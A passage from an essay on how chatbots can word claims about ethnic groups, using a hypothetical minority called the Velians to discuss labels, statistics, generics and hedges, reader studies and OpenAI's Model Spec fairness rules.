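The same label can imply more in one conversation than in another. Saul notes that social scientists comparing groups can report on each one without suggesting a connection, because they are trying to find out whether there is one. The Velian user asked about Velians, so the chatbot can use the word in its reply without implying much. The chatbot would imply more if it used the word in a summary of the morning's news for someone who hadn't asked about Velians.

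Crime reports may affect readers differently. They mention race so routinely when an offender is black that, in Saul's view, readers don't stop to work out why. She thinks readers are more likely to start associating black people with crime, perhaps without forming any belief about it. Hedging can withdraw an implicature more easily than it can undo an association. "His being Velian had nothing to do with the fraud" withdraws the implicature but pairs "Velian" with "fraud" again. Leaving out "Velian" avoids both the implicature and the association.

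Sometimes a report needs the group label. Saul accepts that religion is relevant when someone commits terrorism explicitly in the name of Islam. A report on arson attacks against Velian shops has to mention whose shops they were. In the story about the wages box, a chatbot can directly state the relevant fact, which is that the woman couldn't read the language of the form.

Saul suggests asking why reports never mention race when white people commit crimes. Developers could turn that question into a test by giving a model 50 court reports that identify the defendant as Velian, and the same 50 reports with a defendant from the majority, then comparing the summaries. If the model kept the defendant's origin in 40 summaries about Velians and only 3 of the others, it would be treating origin as relevant mainly when the defendant was Velian.

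### A statistic

A statistic needs more context than an incident does, but one sentence can hold most of it. For the Velians, a chatbot could write:

> According to the justice ministry, courts convicted 150 of the country's 50,000 Velian adults of benefit fraud last year (3 in 1,000), compared with 950 of the 950,000 other adults (1 in 1,000).

The sentence is long, and a chatbot may shorten it to sound friendlier. The table shows the problems this can cause.

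| Missing part | Shortened claim | What a reader may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The year | "3 in 1,000 Velian adults have a conviction for benefit fraud" | The other 997 have never had one |
| The comparison group | "Courts convicted 3 in 1,000 Velian adults last year" | The rate for other adults is much the same, or almost zero |
| The rates themselves | "Velians were three times as likely to have a conviction last year" | A large share of Velians are offenders |
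| What the ministry counted | "3 in 1,000 Velian adults committed benefit fraud last year" | The courts caught everyone, and convicted nobody by mistake |

The choice of population also affects the comparison. All 1,100 convictions were of benefit claimants. Among claimants, courts convicted 150 of 20,000 Velians (7.5 in 1,000) and 950 of 180,000 others (5.3 in 1,000). The Velian rate is therefore 1.4 times as high among claimants, compared with three times as high among adults. A chatbot that has both ratios should usually give both. If it gives only one, it should say whether that ratio is for adults or claimants.

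Uncertainty depends on where the number came from. In a survey of 200 people, chance affects who takes part, so the chatbot should give a range as well as the 1.5% who admitted to fraud. The ministry counted every conviction, so last year's 150 doesn't have this uncertainty, but it may not be typical of other years. If convictions happen independently, the yearly total will usually differ from the average by no more than about twice the average's square root, which here means a total between about 126 and 174. That corresponds to 2.5 to 3.5 convictions per 1,000 Velian adults, well above the rate for other adults, so luck is a poor explanation for the difference. But convictions aren't always independent. If investigators caught 60 people in a single operation, last year might have been unusual.

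The hedge should go with the part of the claim that is in doubt. "Velians may have had a higher conviction rate last year" casts doubt on something the ministry has counted. Readers may also still assume that Velians commit proportionally more fraud. A better version is "Velians had a higher conviction rate last year, but investigators may have checked their claims more closely."

### A generic

"Velians work in hotels" gives no number, so a chatbot that uses the sentence should show in another way how strong the claim is. Adding "typically" or "often" is a weak solution, because people infer a larger share from these words than the sentence needs to be true. "About a third of Velians in this town work in hotels" is clearer and barely longer.

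Adding "may" to a generic makes it more ambiguous. "Velians may work in hotels" could mean that the generalization might be true, that some Velians might work in hotels, or that the law allows Velians to work there, so a Velian looking for work could mistake it for legal advice.

"The study suggests that Velians work in hotels" is less ambiguous, but it still contains the generic. "Suggests" expresses caution about the study, but a reader who trusts the study still won't know whether the figure was 31% or 90%. The hedge would also be odd if the study had counted every hotel worker in the country, because the number would then be fairly certain and only the wording would be vague.

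A generic also leaves listeners to infer a cause, which worries Haslanger. The chatbot should give the cause if there is evidence for it, and otherwise say that nobody has established why the pattern exists.

Suppose the licensing board's records show that it rejected the diplomas of 80% of the Velian engineers who arrived in the past ten years, and that these engineers then took other work. "Velians don't work as engineers" would be a misleading summary. A better one is "Most Velian engineers who arrived in the past ten years do other work, because the licensing board rejected their diplomas." This is hardly a generic any more, but readers lose nothing by the change, and they learn how common the pattern is, whom it covers and what caused it.

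Some generics, such as "Nurses take pulses" and "Velians speak Velian", need no hedge. When a claim does need one, using several can hide the reason for doubt. A reader of "Some research suggests that certain Velians may tend to work in hotels" can't tell whether the researchers asked too few people, studied only one town or got inconsistent results.

### How readers respond to hedges

*Generics in science communication* compared how readers rate several of these wordings. The researchers analysed answers from 432 people, of whom 192 were laypeople with at most an undergraduate degree and 240 had a graduate or professional degree, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. Each person rated 18 one-sentence research findings, such as one about statins and heart disease. Six were bare generics, six were in the past tense, and six had an epistemic hedge, which was "might" in two and "the study suggests"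 in four. The wording of each finding varied between people.

People used five-point scales to rate how widely each finding applied (from only the people studied to everyone), its credibility, and its impact, meaning how likely they were to read more about it, share it or use it. The researchers also collected 50 responses each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. The table shows how the average ratings, with people and models combined, differed from those for bare generics.

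| Wording | How widely it applies | Credibility | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | −0.36 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| "Might" or "the study suggests" | −0.30 | −0.14 | −0.07 |

Both wordings made findings seem narrower, by about a third of a step on the scale. The past tense also made them more credible, but only by a twentieth of a step, too little to matter much, and most of that gain seems to have come from experts. With the past tense, psychologists' credibility ratings rose by 0.11 more than laypeople's, and biomedical researchers' rose by 0.24 more. Since the average gain was only 0.05, laypeople's ratings probably rose little or not at all. So an ordinary user may find "Courts convicted 150 Velians last year" no more believable than "Velians commit benefit fraud". The reason to write the first sentence is that it is more accurate.

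The past tense also lowered psychologists' ratings of how widely a finding applied by 0.49 more than it lowered laypeople's. The researchers warn that writing in the past tense may therefore not reliably stop laypeople from generalizing too far. To make clear that a survey covered one town, a chatbot should name the town.

Hedges made findings less credible, but this is a problem only when the evidence is good. A hedge should lower users' confidence when a chatbot relies on one small survey, but the same hedge on a complete count makes them doubt a fact for no reason.

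The hedged ratings, which averaged −0.14 for the effect on credibility, combine two phrases. A third of the hedged findings used "might" and the rest used "the study suggests". If "the study suggests" had no effect, "might" would have lowered credibility by about 0.42, but other combinations would fit equally well. There is some indirect evidence that readers prefer "the study suggests". When the researchers asked how best to report a statistically significant, medium-sized effect, 64% of people chose that phrase, 16% chose the past tense and 6% chose the bare generic.

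One participant objected that nobody needs a study to say that a treatment "might" work. The same objection applies to "Some Velians may commit benefit fraud". Another participant thought that "was an effective treatment" could mean that the treatment had stopped working. A date removes that ambiguity, so "In 2025, 31% of Velians in the town worked in hotels" doesn't suggest that they have since left.

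Mentioning a study doesn't always make a claim more cautious. *Generics in science communication* describes 2019 research by Jasmine DeJesus and colleagues on generics in psychology articles, which distinguished hedged generics from framed generics, those that begin with a phrase such as "the study demonstrates that". Undergraduates often judged framed generics at least as conclusive, important and widely applicable as bare ones, whereas hedges tended to weaken a claim. "An audit demonstrates that Velians commit benefit fraud" could therefore persuade readers more than "Velians commit benefit fraud" would.

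A chatbot that copies its wording from a research article can copy an exaggeration. *Generics in science communication* reports that many scientists use generics even when their samples are small and unrepresentative. If the chatbot finds "Velians distrust banks" in an abstract, it should check how many Velians the researchers asked, and where, before repeating the claim.

The two models seemed less cautious than people. Compared with laypeople, ChatGPT-5 rated findings 0.25 higher for how widely they applied and 1.05 higher for credibility, while DeepSeek rated them 0.53 and 0.69 higher. Using the past tense also lowered the models' ratings of how widely findings applied less than it lowered laypeople's, if at all. When asked for the best wording, ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic 52% of the time, and one of its answers included the explanation that hedging could weaken the message for non-experts.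 DeepSeek chose "the study suggests" 56% of the time.

Some of the models' confidence may have been justified, because they could draw on other research about the same findings, which DeepSeek often cited to explain its ratings. Both models are now more than a year old, and the findings came from medicine and psychology, so newer models might treat a claim about an immigrant community differently. Even so, a developer shouldn't assume that a model will keep a source's hedges.

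### OpenAI's published rules

Developers can also write rules about such claims. OpenAI has published its rules in the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its formal framework for model behaviour. The *Model Spec* (October 2025) has a fairness rule that tells models to ignore irrelevant details and apply the same standards to similar cases. In one example, a model has to give the same score to identical proofs by students called Mike and Maria. Developers could test wording in a similar way, by comparing a model's summaries of court reports about Velians with its summaries of reports about other defendants.

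Under the fairness rule, models should also not avoid discussing differences between groups. In its example, a user asks for scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, by ethnicity and parents' education. The approved answer cites the College Board and gives average scores for students finishing high school in 2024, including 1228 for Asian students and 1083 for white students. It adds that many factors influence the differences, including socioeconomic status and access to good education.

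The approved answer gives the source, year, population and comparison groups, which is most of what a statistic needs. It would also help to know how much scores vary within each group, because many white students outscore many Asian students despite the 145-point gap between averages. The remark about underlying factors is weaker because it doesn't state how much of the gap each factor explains, and a model could attach it to almost any difference between groups.

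Another rule forbids language that demeans protected groups, such as races and religions. It would probably forbid "Velians are fraudsters", but it is less clear whether it would forbid "Velians commit benefit fraud". The rule is easier to apply to requests to exclude people. In one example, a user asks for a flatmate advertisement that specifies "no white people", and the model should write it without that condition. The model is allowed to write one that specifies "no parents". Presumably it should leave out "no Velians" if a landlord asked for that, whatever an audit found about fraud.

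On honesty, OpenAI tells models not to withhold information that would materially change a user's understanding, and to make uncertainty clear when necessary. This counts against reporting that Velians have three times the conviction rate without adding that the rate is 0.3%. The guidance doesn't require a model to put "Velian" in a summary of how the man claimed benefit at two addresses, since readers can understand the fraud without it. But if a user asks whether the man was Velian, the model should answer truthfully. OpenAI also warns against "excessive qualifications" where there is no real dispute.

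Developers can override the default rules on honesty and objectivity with explicit instructions, but not the rules on fairness and demeaning language. A newspaper could therefore have a model argue for lower immigration, but not have it insult immigrants.

None of these rules distinguishes a generic from a percentage or covers what a model should do with five cases that a user has selected. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. That update is more relevant to a user who asks "Why do Velians cheat?", which assumes that they do, than to the Velian user, who asks whether they do. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI acknowledged that its released models didn't yet fully reflect its rules, so the published text isn't proof of how ChatGPT will answer.

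### Two answers to the Velian user

If the chatbot has only the five stories, it could answer:

> These stories report that courts convicted five people of benefit fraud. They can't show how common benefit fraud is among Velians, or how that compares with other people, because newspapers rarely report on people who claim correctly. How did you find the stories? I can look for national figures that cover everyone.

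The answer uses "five people" because the user already knows that they are Velian. "Convicted" describes what the courts did without implying that every conviction was right. "More or less common" leaves both possibilities open because the chatbot has no more evidence for a reassurance than for an accusation.

The main limit on these stories as evidence is how someone chose them. The answer explains this and includes a question about how the user found them. Saying only that "these cases may not be typical" would be weaker, because people generalize even from cases they know are unusual. The answer leaves out "not all Velians are like this" because that would suggest that many are. It also gives no cause, since there is no established pattern to explain.

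Supporters of all four views could accept most of this answer but might change some details. Someone who wants to avoid generics might add that nothing in the stories shows that being Velian makes anyone dishonest. That would address what the user may be thinking without claiming anything about fraud rates. Someone who wants to report measured differences would probably have the chatbot search for figures at once instead of offering to. Someone who demands more evidence for harmful claims would worry about what the search might find and wouldn't want the chatbot to present the survey of 200 Velians as an answer. Supporters of Zhu's proposal might also ask why the user wants to know, since a student writing about newspapers and a landlord choosing a tenant need different information.

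Now suppose the chatbot has the national figures, including the auditor's findings and the number of people who claim benefits. It could answer:

> A national audit of every file found that about 2 in 100 Velian adults committed benefit fraud last year, compared with about 1 in 100 other adults. The rates differ because a larger share of Velians claim benefits. Among claimants, about 5 in 100 committed fraud in each group. The audit didn't cover why more Velians claim.

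This answer uses the auditor's figures because the user asked about fraud, and conviction rates would make the difference look larger than it is. It avoids "the audit suggests" because the auditor examined every file. "Last year" keeps the rate from sounding like a permanent fact about Velians. "About 98 in 100 did not" serves as an individuation hedge and, unlike "everyone is different", shows how many people the claim doesn't fit.

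The chatbot can safely say "accounts for" because claimants in the two groups offend at the same rate. It is still unclear why more Velians claim, so that is the only thing the chatbot says it doesn't know. Without that sentence, one reader might assume that Velians are lazy and another that employers discriminate against them. If the user then asked about a particular Velian tenant, the chatbot should add that the rate can't show whether she has committed fraud.

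The four views differ more about this answer. Someone who wants to report measured differences might add that the Velian rate is about twice as high. Readers can work that out from the answer, but the chatbot shouldn't say "twice" without giving both rates, because a reader who repeats only that word will make fraud sound common. Someone who demands more evidence for harmful claims would have little reason to object to evidence from an audit of every file. They might still put the comparison between claimants first, in case a landlord stops reading after the second sentence.

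A person who wants to avoid generics would accept the rates but might replace "a larger share of Velians claim benefits" with the shares themselves, 40% of Velian adults and about 19% of others. That would make the answer longer and more precise. Zhu's view would allow a generic that states a cause, such as "Velians who arrived recently claim benefits more often because licensing boards reject their diplomas". The chatbot could write that if researchers had traced the extra claims to rejected diplomas and shown that recent arrivals made them. Otherwise it should keep the sentence saying the audit didn't look into the reason.
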